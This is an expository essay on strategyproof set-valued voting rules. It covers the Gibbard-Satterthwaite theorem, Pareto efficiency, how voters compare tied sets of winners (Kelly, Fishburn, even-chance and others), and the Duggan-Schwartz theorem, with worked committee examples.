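# Strategyproof set-valued voting rules: what ex post efficiency leaves possible

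## Voting rules that return several winners

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision. A voting rule is a fixed procedure that takes each voter's ranking of the alternatives, such as candidates for an office or sites for a school, and returns a result. Under many rules, a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. A rule is strategyproof if it never allows this.

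In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that, with three or more alternatives, few rules besides dictatorship are strategyproof if they always return exactly one winner. Their theorem does not cover set-valued rules, which may return several tied winners. Strategyproofness is less restrictive for these rules, and the question is how many strategyproof rules are also efficient, meaning that they never return an alternative when another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone.

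### Profiles and rules

Take a committee of three that has to fill one post and has five candidates, *a* to *e*.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *a* | *d* | *e* | *b* | *c* |
| Voter 2 | *b* | *d* | *c* | *e* | *a* |
| Voter 3 | *c* | *d* | *a* | *b* | *e* |

Such a list, with one ranking for each voter, is called a profile. The rankings here are strict, meaning they contain no ties. A weak ranking may contain ties, as it would if voter 1 put *a* and *d* joint first. In *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) see little reason to assume that all voters have strict rankings. Someone who cares strongly about the environment may find every party that denies climate change equally unacceptable, and strictly ranking twenty alternatives is hard for anyone.

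A set-valued voting rule assigns a non-empty set of alternatives to every profile, whereas a single-winner rule assigns one alternative. Much of the literature calls set-valued rules social choice correspondences. Plurality, for example, gives each alternative a point for every voter who ranks it first and returns all alternatives with the highest score. On the committee's profile, *a*, *b* and *c* have one point each, so plurality returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

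If the committee breaks ties alphabetically, the rule always returns a single winner, here *a*, whom voter 2 ranks last. If voter 2 pretends that *c* is his favourite, *c* has two points and wins outright. He prefers *c* to *a*, so he gains by misreporting. Conitzer and Walsh open *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* with an election of the same form. They explain that such manipulation matters because tactical votes can hide how popular an alternative really is and because they give well-informed voters an advantage.

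Voter 2 must know how the others will vote to see his opportunity. In a small committee he may well know, and in a national election opinion polls give him a fair idea. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) also defends assuming this knowledge as a worst case, because a designer who cannot tell what a manipulator will know should assume that he knows everything.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

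The theorem concerns single-winner rules that accept every possible profile of strict rankings. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter, at any profile, can obtain a winner he prefers by misreporting his ranking. It is non-imposing if every alternative wins at some profile. It is dictatorial if there is one fixed voter whose top-ranked alternative wins at every profile. With these definitions the statement is short:

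*If there are at least three alternatives, every single-winner rule that is strategyproof and non-imposing is dictatorial.*

Grossi notes that the converse also holds. A dictator always gets his favourite, so he cannot gain by lying, and nobody else's ranking has any effect.

The condition on the number of alternatives and non-imposition are both necessary. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator. With five alternatives, a rule that discards three in advance and holds a majority vote between the other two is also strategyproof and has no dictator, but it violates non-imposition because the discarded alternatives can never win.

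The idea behind the theorem is easiest to see with two voters, as in *Lecture 2* (Demuynck, 2026), which assumes unanimity (an alternative that everyone ranks first must win) instead of non-imposition. Under a strategyproof and unanimous rule, an alternative never wins if both voters prefer another. When a voter moves a single alternative up or down his ranking, the winner either stays the same or changes to or from that alternative. Suppose that voter 1 likes *a* best, voter 2 likes *b* best, and some third alternative *c* wins. If voter 1 lifts *b* to second place, the winner must now be *b* or *c*, and since both voters prefer *b* to *c*, it is *b*. It remains *b* if voter 2 then lifts *a* to second place. But if the voters make these changes in the opposite order, the same reasoning gives *a* as the winner at the same final profile, which is impossible. So one of the two favourites always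 wins. Comparing profiles, a step that requires a third alternative, then shows that a voter who prevails in one disagreement prevails in all of them. Demuynck extends the result to larger electorates by induction, treating two voters as one.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a more general theorem about game forms, which are games with the players' utilities left out. He proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever his utilities are. Satterthwaite reached the voting theorem independently and published it in 1975.

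### Why a fair rule needs ties

Duggan and Schwartz (2000) point out that the theorem assumes there are no ties. This is a strong assumption. Anonymity and neutrality are two modest fairness requirements. A rule is anonymous if the result does not change when voters swap rankings among themselves. It is neutral if renaming the alternatives renames the result in the same way and changes nothing else.

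Suppose there are two voters and two alternatives. Voter 1 ranks *x* above *y*, voter 2 ranks *y* above *x*, and a single-winner rule picks *x*. After exchanging *x* and *y* in both rankings, the winner must be *y* by neutrality. But the new profile is the old one with the voters' rankings swapped, so by anonymity the winner must still be *x*. The same contradiction arises if the rule starts by picking *y*. A single-winner rule therefore has to favour one of the voters or one of the alternatives, although the profile gives no reason to do either. A set-valued rule can avoid this by returning {*x*, *y*}.

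*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) gives this proof, along with the general condition, which is due to Hervé Moulin. No single-winner rule is both anonymous and neutral exactly when the number of alternatives is a sum of divisors, each greater than 1, of the number of voters. Two alternatives with two voters meet this condition, as do three with three. The hiring committee does not, because the only divisor available is 3 and no sum of threes makes 5. It could therefore in principle have an anonymous and neutral single-winner rule, but such a rule has serious drawbacks if it must also be efficient.

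*Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* (2021) gives the usual reason for requiring fairness, which is that elections should be unbiased. A dictatorship is not anonymous, so for three or more alternatives the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out every strategyproof, anonymous and non-imposing rule with a single winner. Allowing ties removes the conflict between fairness and single winners, but it is much harder to determine whether it also removes the conflict between fairness and strategyproofness.

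### The chosen set as a shortlist

A committee that returns {*a*, *b*, *c*} still has only one post to fill. The set is a shortlist: someone or something will later pick one member of it, perhaps by drawing lots, perhaps through the chair's casting vote, perhaps after another round of interviews. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, call such a set an interim outcome. Their examples include a jury that nominates finalists and a department that identifies a pool of acceptable hires. (If the committee were hiring all three people, the set would itself be the final outcome, and voters would judge it differently.)

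Conitzer and Walsh object to the shortlist reading because most elections must end with one winner. If everyone knows in advance how that winner will be chosen from the set, for example by taking the alphabetically first candidate, then the set-valued rule and this last step together form an ordinary single-winner rule, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies. In the example above, plurality returned a fair three-way tie, but alphabetical tie-breaking gave voter 2 a reason to lie. Drawing lots does not give complete protection either, because a second theorem, which Gibbard proved in 1977, covers rules that use chance.

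The objection is right when tie-breaking is fixed. Results on set-valued rules therefore apply only where voters are uncertain, when they vote, how the final winner will be chosen. This is realistic if the choice is left to a chair whose preferences nobody knows or depends on interviews that have not yet taken place, but much less so if the bylaws specify the tie-break. Because of this uncertainty, strategyproofness has no single definition for these rules. It depends on how a voter compares one set of possible winners with another.

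### Ex post efficiency

One alternative Pareto-dominates another if no voter ranks it lower and at least one voter ranks it higher. A set-valued rule is ex post efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if it never returns a set containing a Pareto-dominated alternative. The efficiency is called "ex post" because it holds after the final draw, whichever member of the set wins.

In the committee's profile, all three voters rank *d* above *e*, so an efficient rule cannot return *e*. Only *d* dominates *e*, and voter 1 prefers *e* to both *b* and *c*. Efficiency still doesn't exclude *b* or *c*, because each is some voter's favourite.

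When rankings are strict, every ex post efficient rule is unanimous, meaning that it returns {*x*} whenever all voters rank *x* first. In that case every voter strictly prefers *x* to any other alternative *y*, so *x* Pareto-dominates *y* and an efficient rule cannot return *y*. Since the rule must return at least one alternative, it returns only *x*. Every ex post efficient rule is also non-imposing, which for a set-valued rule means that each alternative is the only one returned at some profile. This follows from unanimity because voters may hold any ranking, so for each alternative there is a profile at which all of them rank it first.

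So any theorem about all non-imposing rules also applies to all efficient ones. Grossi records both implications, and neither converse holds. A rule that returns {*x*} when everybody ranks *x* first and all alternatives otherwise is unanimous but not efficient, because its output on the committee's profile includes *e*. A rule that returns whichever alternative voter 1 ranks last is non-imposing but not unanimous, because when all voters have the same ranking it returns the alternative they all rank last.

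For strategyproof single-winner rules, the three conditions are equivalent because strategyproofness and non-imposition together imply efficiency, so textbooks can state the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem with any of them. For set-valued rules, the choice of condition matters. As Brandt and colleagues point out, non-imposition is almost imperative when there is one winner, but a set-valued rule can fail it by always returning at least two alternatives. Some applications might want such a rule, but efficiency forbids it, because an efficient rule must return a single alternative whenever all voters agree on the best one.

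The committee also cannot have a single-winner rule that is efficient, anonymous and neutral. Suppose the three rankings are *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*; *b*, *c*, *a*, *d*, *e*; and *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*, *e*. Renaming *a* as *b*, *b* as *c*, and *c* as *a* gives the same three rankings, but held by different voters. An anonymous and neutral rule must therefore pick a winner that the renaming leaves unchanged, which can only be *d* or *e*. But everyone prefers *a* to both of them, so neither is efficient. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (2015) finds that the same impossibility holds for most numbers of voters and alternatives.

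### Dictators, pairs of dictators and nominators

Efficient rules can still distribute power very unevenly. A set-valued rule is dictatorial if the chosen set always lies within the top-ranked alternatives of one fixed voter. With strict rankings, that voter has only one top-ranked alternative, so the rule returns it alone. A rule is bidictatorial if the chosen set always lies within the top-ranked alternatives of two fixed voters taken together. If these are voters 1 and 2 on the committee, the rule may return {*a*}, {*b*} or {*a*, *b*}, but it cannot choose voter 3's favourite.

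Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, consider both kinds of rule undesirable for this reason. Allan Feldman, who introduced rules of the second kind in 1980, called such a pair a duumvirate. Karmokar and colleagues use "bi-dictatorial" more narrowly, for rules that always return both voters' favourites.

A nominator, which some authors call a weak dictator, is a voter who always gets at least one of his top-ranked alternatives into the chosen set. He can force any alternative into the set by ranking it alone at the top, even if everyone else ranks it last, but he cannot necessarily keep others out. Every dictator is a nominator, and a rule can have many nominators.

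Two rules serve as benchmarks in what follows, and both return every voter's first choice. The omninomination rule returns only those alternatives that at least one voter ranks first, which gives {*a*, *b*, *c*} on the committee's profile. The Pareto rule returns every alternative that no other alternative Pareto-dominates. On the same profile it returns {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*}, which includes *d* even though every voter ranks it second.

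An efficient rule can return only alternatives in the Pareto rule's set. If every voter is a nominator and rankings are strict, it must also return every alternative in the omninomination rule's set. On this profile, efficient rules with three nominators can therefore differ only in whether they include *d*.

This nesting can fail with weak rankings, which allow ties. If voter 1 ranks *a* and *d* tied at the top and nothing else changes, then *d* Pareto-dominates *a*, because voters 2 and 3 both prefer *d* and voter 1 is indifferent.

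| Rule | Strict rankings | Voter 1 has *a* and *d* level |
|---|---|---|
| All favourites of voter 1 | {*a*} | {*a*, *d*} |
| All favourites of voters 1 and 2 | {*a*, *b*} | {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
| Omninomination rule | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} |
| Pareto rule | {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} | {*b*, *c*, *d*} |

With strict rankings, all four rules are efficient at every profile, since nothing can Pareto-dominate an alternative that some voter ranks strictly first. With the tie, the first three rules return *a* and are therefore inefficient. The Pareto rule drops *a* and keeps *d*, and voter 1 remains a nominator under it. In general, the Pareto rule always returns at least one of each voter's favourites, because any alternative that dominates a favourite must itself be a favourite of that voter. A dictatorship of voter 1 can also be efficient here, but only if it returns {*d*}, so the rankings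 of voters 2 and 3 must decide between his two favourites.

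## How voters compare sets of possible winners

On the hiring committee, voter 2 can turn plurality's three-way tie {*a*, *b*, *c*} into {*c*} by pretending that *c* is his favourite. This lie helped him under alphabetical tie-breaking, but if he does not know how the committee will break ties, it could help or hurt him, because it removes both *a*, whom he ranks last, and *b*, whom he ranks first. A cautious voter might lie, while a hopeful voter with the same ranking might not.

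Whether a voter's lie counts as a manipulation depends on the set comparison, the principle that derives his preferences over sets from his ranking of alternatives. *Manipulation of social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (2025) requires only that this principle order single-member sets as the voter orders their members. All other comparisons depend on what the voter believes about how the tie will be broken.

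A rule could avoid the problem by asking voters to rank the sets themselves, as do the rules that Salvador Barberà, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen study in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences* (2001). This is difficult in practice because four alternatives already form 15 non-empty sets, and twenty form more than a million. Brandt and Brill therefore treat rankings of alternatives as the natural starting point in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Strategyproofness of Irresolute Social Choice Functions*.

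In the examples below, the voter ranks *a* first, then *b*, *c* and *d*, unless stated otherwise.

### Kelly: nothing known about the tie-break

Kelly (1977), in *Strategy-Proofness and Social Choice Functions without Singlevaluedness*, used a very cautious comparison. A voter weakly prefers *X* to *Y* if

*x* is at least as good as *y*, for every *x* in *X* and every *y* in *Y*.

The preference is strict if *x* is better than *y* in at least one of these pairs. Even the worst member of *X* must therefore be at least as good as the best member of *Y*. With strict rankings, two different sets can meet this condition only if they have at most one alternative in common. The voter prefers {*a*, *b*} to {*c*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*} to {*b*, *c*}, and {*a*} to {*a*, *b*}. (Karmokar and colleagues word the condition more strictly, with every member of *X* better than every member of *Y*, which would leave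 the last two pairs unranked.)

Kelly's comparison suits a voter who knows nothing about how ties will be broken. Brandt and colleagues justify it with lotteries. A voter strictly prefers *X* to *Y* in Kelly's sense exactly when every lottery over *X* that gives each member a positive chance has a higher expected utility than every such lottery over *Y*, for any utility function that fits his ranking.

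Kelly's comparison does not rank {*a*, *b*} above {*a*, *b*, *c*}, even though the larger set only adds a worse alternative. A voter who knows nothing about the tie-break can't rule out that it would select *b* from the smaller set and *a* from the larger one. Of the 105 pairs of sets that four alternatives allow, Kelly's comparison ranks only 45.

A gain in Kelly's sense is hard to dispute, yet common rules let voters gain this way by misreporting their preferences. In an example from *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, two voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*, two rank *c*, *a*, *b*, and a fifth ranks *b*, *c*, *a*. Plurality returns {*a*, *c*}, but if the fifth voter moves *c* to the top, it returns {*c*}. This voter prefers *c* to *a*, so the change cannot hurt them, and it helps whenever the tie-break would have selected *a*. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*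 (2010) calls Kelly-strategyproofness a very weak condition but notes that most well-known rules violate it when voters may submit rankings with ties.

### Fishburn: a chair with an unknown ranking

Voters often know a little more than Kelly's comparison assumes. Suppose they know that a chair will select his favorite member of whatever set the rule returns, using a ranking that is the same for every set but that nobody else knows. If the chair selects *b* from {*a*, *b*}, he prefers *b* to *a*, so he will not select *a* from {*a*, *b*, *c*}. Adding *c* can therefore change his selection only to *c*. A voter who likes *c* least can then safely prefer {*a*, *b*} to {*a*, *b*, *c*}.

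Write *X* − *Y* for the alternatives that are in *X* but not in *Y*. Fishburn's comparison has two parts. A voter weakly prefers *X* to *Y* if

every member of *X* − *Y* is at least as good as every member of *Y*, and every member of *X* is at least as good as every member of *Y* − *X*.

Again, the preference is strict if at least one of these pairs is strict. A part that refers to an empty set holds automatically. With strict rankings, the condition means that the voter ranks the alternatives found only in *X* first, the shared ones next, and those found only in *Y* last. This comparison ranks 58 of the 105 pairs of sets, including all 45 that Kelly's comparison ranks.

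The name is slightly misleading because Fishburn (1972), in *Even-chance lotteries in social choice theory*, proposed only axioms for comparing sets. Peter Gärdenfors later named the comparison after him because it is the weakest one that satisfies a certain group of those axioms.

A second justification for Fishburn's comparison uses a lottery instead of a chair to pick the winner. Each alternative has a fixed positive weight, unknown to the voter, and its chance of winning from a given set is proportional to that weight. The voter prefers *X* to *Y* in Fishburn's sense if *X* has the higher expected utility for all possible weights and all utility functions that fit his ranking. Kelly's comparison also allows for unknown lotteries, but the probabilities in one set need not be related to those in another. *Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) sets out how these comparisons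 correspond to tie-breaking assumptions.

In 1976, Gärdenfors suggested a comparison that ranks more pairs of sets. He appealed to the sure-thing principle, which says that a person choosing between two options can ignore whatever they have in common. If one set contains the other, his comparison agrees with Fishburn's. If neither contains the other, a voter weakly prefers *X* to *Y* when every member of *X* − *Y* is at least as good as every member of *Y* − *X*, wherever the shared alternatives stand in his ranking. A voter who ranks *a* above *b* and *b* above *c* therefore prefers {*a*, *b*} to {*a*, *c*}. Fishburn's comparison does not rank this pair, because a chair who ranks *b* above *a* and *a* above *c* would select *b* from the first set and *a*, which the voter prefers, from the second.

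Gärdenfors's comparison ranks 77 of the 105 pairs but is harder to defend. Brandt and Brill know of no belief about lotteries that would justify it. It also puts {*a*, *b*, *c*} above {*a*, *d*}, because *b* and *c* are both better than *d*. But if the committee draws lots with equal chances, *a* wins with probability 1/3 from the first set and 1/2 from the second, so a voter who cares mostly about *a* would prefer the second.

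### Optimists and pessimists

An optimist judges a set only by its best member, and a pessimist only by its worst. In the notation of Ianovski (2016), in *Two Statements of the Duggan-Schwartz Theorem*, where best(*X*) and worst(*X*) are the alternatives in *X* that the voter ranks highest and lowest,

an optimist weakly prefers *X* to *Y* if best(*X*) is at least as good as best(*Y*), and a pessimist does so if worst(*X*) is at least as good as worst(*Y*).

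The optimist acts as if the tie-break will favour him, and the pessimist as if it will go against him. Both can compare any two sets, but they are often indifferent. For example, the optimist is equally happy with {*a*} and {*a*, *d*}, and the pessimist with {*d*} and the set of all four alternatives.

In *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule*, Feldman (1979) describes both optimism and pessimism as extreme attitudes. There are finer versions, such as Prasanta Pattanaik's, in which a voter who finds the worst members of two sets equally bad then compares the second-worst. The coarse versions are still useful because they separate two ways a voter can gain from a misreport, which are bringing something better into the set and removing the worst of what was there. If a rule is immune to manipulation by optimists and pessimists, no voter can do either.

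### Equal chances

Under an even-chance rule, each member of the chosen set *X* wins with probability 1/|*X*|, where |*X*| is the number of alternatives in *X*. The voter knows these probabilities, but a ranking doesn't reveal how much better he finds one alternative than another. The standard test is stochastic dominance. For any alternative *z*, let *U*(*z*) be the set of alternatives that the voter finds at least as good as *z*. He weakly prefers *X* to *Y* if

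|*X* ∩ *U*(*z*)| / |*X*| ≥ |*Y* ∩ *U*(*z*)| / |*Y*|, for every alternative *z*,

and strictly prefers it if at least one inequality is strict. With strict rankings, this compares how much of each set lies in the voter's top one, top two, top three and so on. For {*a*, *b*, *d*} these shares are 1/3, 2/3 and 2/3. For {*a*, *c*, *d*} they are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, so the first set is better.

The test gives the same answer as expected utility does for every utility function that fits the ranking. To see why, let *u* be such a function and split it into steps: *s*₁ = *u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*), *s*₂ = *u*(*b*) − *u*(*c*) and *s*₃ = *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*), all of them positive. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the shares of a set in the voter's top one, two and three, then its expected utility is

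*u*(*d*) + *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + *s*₃*p*₃.

If none of *X*'s shares is lower than the corresponding share for *Y*, *X* is at least as good whatever the sizes of the steps. If some share is lower, *X* is worse under a utility function with a large enough step at that point.

Stochastic dominance does not rank {*a*, *c*} against {*b*}. Half of {*a*, *c*} is in the voter's top one, compared with none of {*b*}, but all of {*b*} is in his top two, compared with half of {*a*, *c*}. He prefers {*b*} if *u*(*b*) is more than the average of *u*(*a*) and *u*(*c*), which his ranking does not determine. Stochastic dominance ranks 78 of the 105 pairs of sets.

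### Conditional expected utility

A voter may also believe that some alternatives are more likely than others to survive the final stage. Barberà, Dutta and Sen model this with a prior *λ*, which gives each alternative a positive probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Once the rule has returned *X*, the voter rescales the probabilities of its members so that they add up to 1 again. The set is then worth

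the sum of *λ*(*x*)*u*(*x*) over all *x* in *X*, divided by the sum of *λ*(*x*) over all *x* in *X*.

This is Bayesian updating after learning that the winner will come from *X*. Voters may hold different priors, or they may share one, as in *Strategy-proof social choice correspondences for conditional expected utility maximizers* (2025). If the prior gives all alternatives the same probability, the formula gives the average utility of the set's members, as under an even-chance rule.

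Karmokar and colleagues give an example with three alternatives. A voter's utilities are 1 for *a*, 2 for *b* and 3 for *c*, and his prior probabilities for them are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. He prefers {*b*}, which is worth 2, to {*a*, *c*}, which is worth 11/7, or about 1.57, because *a* is much more likely to win than *c*. If *a* and *c* were equally likely, {*a*, *c*} would also be worth 2, and he would be indifferent.

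A voter's utilities and prior together determine a complete ranking of all sets. Unequal priors also drastically affect which rules are strategyproof, as a later section explains.

### Four pairs of sets

The table applies the comparisons to a voter with the ranking *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*. Each cell gives the set the voter prefers. "Level" means he is indifferent, and "open" means the comparison does not rank the pair.

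| Comparison | {*a*} or {*a*, *b*} | {*a*, *b*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *c*} or {*b*} | {*a*, *b*, *d*} or {*a*, *c*, *d*} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | {*a*} | open | open | open |
| Fishburn | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | open | open |
| Gärdenfors | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | open | {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
| Optimist | level | level | {*a*, *c*} | level |
| Pessimist | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | {*b*} | level |
| Equal chances, stochastic dominance | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | open | {*a*, *b*, *d*} |
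| Conditional expected utility | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} | depends on utilities and prior | depends on utilities and prior |

In the last column, replacing *c* with the better alternative *b* is an improvement if all chances are equal. With an unequal prior, it can make the set worse, because it also changes the chances of *a* and *d*. Suppose the prior is 0.4 for *a*, 0.4 for *b*, and 0.1 each for *c* and *d*, and the utilities are 10, 2, 1 and 0. Then {*a*, *b*, *d*} is worth about 5.3 and {*a*, *c*, *d*} about 6.8, because *b* lowers *a*'s chance of winning much more than *c* does. Fishburn's comparison allows for every prior, so it cannot rank these two sets.

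### What to do with incomparable sets

Suppose that a voter can change the chosen set from {*a*, *c*} to {*b*} by misreporting his ranking, and that each alternative in the chosen set is equally likely to win the final draw. Whether the misreport raises or lowers his expected utility depends on his utility function.

The strong treatment counts a move to an incomparable set as a manipulation. A rule is strategyproof in this sense only if the set that a voter gets by telling the truth is at least as good as every set he could get by lying. The weak treatment counts only moves to a set that the voter definitely prefers. For even-chance rules, the difference is easy to express in terms of utility:

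- Under strong even-chance strategyproofness, no misreport raises a voter's expected utility for any utility function that fits his ranking.
- Under weak even-chance strategyproofness, no misreport raises it for all of these functions at once.

The strong condition forbids any misreport that increases, for some k, the share of possible winners that are among the voter's top k alternatives. The weak condition forbids such a misreport only if it does not reduce that share for any other k.

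Gibbard used the strong treatment in his 1977 theorem on rules that involve chance. Brandt and Lederer credit Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler with first considering the weak one, in 1986. The strong treatment protects a rule from manipulation whatever the voters' utilities are. But it is very restrictive, because it forbids both a move from {*a*, *c*} to {*b*} and a move from {*b*} to {*a*, *c*}, although no single voter could gain from both.

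The choice of treatment matters less when a comparison ranks more pairs. Optimists and pessimists rank every pair, so the two treatments coincide for them. The difference is large for Kelly's and Fishburn's comparisons, which leave many pairs unranked. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* cites a theorem by Stephen Ching and Lin Zhou (2002) that only dictatorial rules and rules that always return the same set satisfy the strong version of Fishburn-strategyproofness. Here, as usual, the terms Kelly-strategyproofness and Fishburn-strategyproofness refer to the weak treatment.

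### The order of strength

Every strategyproofness condition forbids a list of moves from one set to another. If everything on one condition's list is also on another's, the second condition is at least as strong. For strict rankings this produces two chains, which begin and end in the same way:

strong even-chance → immunity to optimists and pessimists → Fishburn → Kelly

strong even-chance → weak even-chance → Fishburn → Kelly

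If a rule is strongly even-chance strategyproof, neither optimists nor pessimists can gain by misreporting. The strong condition forbids any misreport that raises the share of the chosen set in the voter's top *k* alternatives, for any *k*. Suppose a misreport gives an optimist a better best alternative, which he ranks *k*th. The new set has a member in his top *k* and the old set has none, so the share rises. If a misreport gives a pessimist a better worst alternative, which he ranks *k*th, the new set lies entirely in his top *k* and the old set does not, so the share rises again.

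**Immunity to optimists and pessimists implies Fishburn-strategyproofness.** Suppose a misreport replaces *Y* with a set *X* that the voter prefers in Fishburn's sense. If *X* contains an alternative that is not in *Y*, that alternative is better than everything in *Y*, so an optimist gains. Otherwise *X* is a subset of *Y*, and the removed alternatives are worse than all that remain, so a pessimist gains. Feldman also states this implication. The implication depends on strict rankings. If a voter ranks *a* first and is indifferent between *b* and *c*, he prefers {*a*, *b*} to {*a*, *b*, *c*} in Fishburn's sense, but the best and worst members of the two sets are equally good.

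**Weak even-chance strategyproofness implies Fishburn-strategyproofness.** Suppose again that the voter prefers *X* to *Y* in Fishburn's sense. If the sets share no alternatives, everything in *X* is better than everything in *Y*, so *X* has the higher average utility. If they overlap, two steps turn *Y* into *X*. The first removes the alternatives found only in *Y*, which are the worst in *Y*. The second adds those found only in *X*, which are better than everything in *Y*. Neither step can lower the average utility, and at least one raises it. Moving from *Y* to *X* therefore raises the average for every utility function that fits the ranking, and the weak condition forbids manipulations that do this.

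The strong even-chance condition implies the weak one because a misreport that raises expected utility for all fitting utility functions also raises it for at least one. Fishburn-strategyproofness implies Kelly-strategyproofness because any gain in Kelly's sense is also a gain in Fishburn's.

Weak even-chance strategyproofness and immunity to optimists and pessimists are independent, meaning neither implies the other. Feldman uses the Pareto rule to show that the second does not imply the first. Voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and voter 2 ranks *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*. Both prefer *a* to *b*, so the rule returns {*a*, *c*, *d*}. If voter 1 instead reports *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*, then *b* is no longer dominated but *d* dominates *c*, so the rule returns {*a*, *b*, *d*}. With equal chances, voter 1 gains for every utility function that fits his true ranking, because *b* has replaced *c*. An optimist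 or a pessimist gains nothing, because *a* is still the best member and *d* is still the worst. Feldman proves that neither can ever manipulate the Pareto rule.

The Condorcet rule is an example in the other direction. It returns the alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, if there is one, and otherwise all alternatives. Suppose three voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. Each alternative loses one majority vote, so the rule returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}. If voter 1 moves *b* to the top, *b* beats both others by two votes to one and the rule returns {*b*}. If voter 1 is a pessimist, he gains, because his worst possible winner is now *b* instead of *c*. Under equal chances the two sets are incomparable, because he has given up a one-in-three chance of *a*. Brandt and Lederer prove that the Condorcet rule satisfies weak even-chance strategyproofness for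 strict rankings, even though pessimists can manipulate it.

### Why weaker conditions give stronger theorems

An impossibility theorem in this field typically states that every efficient rule satisfying some strategyproofness condition has an unwelcome feature, such as a dictator. The theorem is stronger if it reaches the same conclusion from a weaker condition, because more rules satisfy that condition and the theorem applies to all of them. Ianovski makes the same point by noting that when more moves count as manipulations, fewer rules are strategyproof, so a theorem covers fewer of them. A positive result is stronger when it establishes a stronger condition, so showing that a rule is Kelly-strategyproof is a much weaker result than showing that it is strategyproof in the strong even-chance sense.

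Weak conditions also make a theorem harder to dismiss. *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* objects that several well-known impossibility theorems assume that a voter with the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* will manipulate if he can change {*a*, *c*} to {*b*}. Perhaps no voter in a given electorate has such preferences, but a designer who knows nothing about the voters' attitudes to risk cannot count on this, and one pessimist is enough to make manipulation possible. Still, these theorems depend on an assumption that voters' rankings alone do not support, while a theorem based on Kelly's comparison needs no such assumption.

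The rankings that voters may submit also matter. A theorem that holds even when all rankings are strict is stronger in one respect, because it does not rely on profiles with ties. Brandt, Saile and Stricker point out that such theorems need more demanding conditions elsewhere. When voters may be indifferent, much weaker assumptions about the tie-break are enough for an impossibility.

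## Optimists and pessimists: why one voter's favourite is always included

The best-known impossibility theorem for set-valued rules and strict rankings comes from John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz. Several earlier theorems had assumed that all voters expect the same lottery over a tied set. This makes sense if ties are broken by drawing lots, but often people settle them. After no candidate won the 1824 US presidential election outright, the House of Representatives chose the president, and its choice surprised some voters more than others. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) therefore allows each voter to have different beliefs about how a tie will be broken. Duggan and Schwartz had circulated a first version of the theorem in a working paper, *Strategic Manipulability is Inescapable* (1992).

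### Four incompatible conditions

The theorem concerns rules that accept every profile of strict rankings. It has four conditions:

- *Nonmanipulability.* No voter can manipulate the rule. A misreport that changes the set from *X* to *Y* counts as a manipulation if, for every lottery on *X* and every lottery on *Y*, some utility function that fits the voter's ranking gives *Y* the higher expected utility. Each lottery gives every member of its set a positive chance.
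- *Citizens' sovereignty.* Every alternative belongs to the chosen set at some profile.
- *No dictator.* There is no voter whose favourite is the only alternative in the set at every profile.
- *Residual resoluteness.* The rule returns a single alternative if all voters have the same ranking, and also if one voter departs from that ranking only by swapping its top two alternatives.

*If there are at least three alternatives, no set-valued rule satisfies all four conditions.*

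Citizens' sovereignty is weaker than non-imposition, because it allows an alternative that can tie for the win but never win alone. The no-dictator condition is very weak, because a rule meets it by returning a tie at even one profile, where no voter's favourite is the only winner. Geist (2009) adds, in a set of slides on the paper titled *Strategic Manipulability without Resoluteness or Shared Beliefs*, that this argument requires every voter to have a favourite at that profile, which can fail if there are infinitely many alternatives.

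Residual resoluteness is harmless in a large electorate. If 99 voters rank *x* first and *y* second, and one voter swaps them but agrees on everything else, few people would object to a rule that returns only *x*. Duggan and Schwartz can't imagine an objection to the condition unless there are only two voters. If those two disagree only about the order of their top two, the condition rules out the fair result {*x*, *y*}. With three or more voters, plurality satisfies residual resoluteness, citizens' sovereignty and the no-dictator condition, so the theorem implies that some voter can manipulate it.

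In the nonmanipulability condition, the utility function is chosen after the voter's beliefs and can depend on them. Take a voter who ranks *a*, *b*, *c* and can change {*a*, *c*} to {*b*}. If he believes *a* would win the tie with probability 99%, and his utilities for *a*, *b* and *c* are 1, 0 and −100, then {*a*, *c*} is worth −0.01 and {*b*} is worth 0, so he gains. The more confident he is that *a* would win, the worse *c* must be for him, but some utility function always makes the change worthwhile. Changing {*b*} to {*a*, *c*} is also a manipulation. If he gives *a* only a 1% chance, utilities of 101, 1 and 0 make {*a*, *c*} worth 1.01 and {*b*} worth 1.

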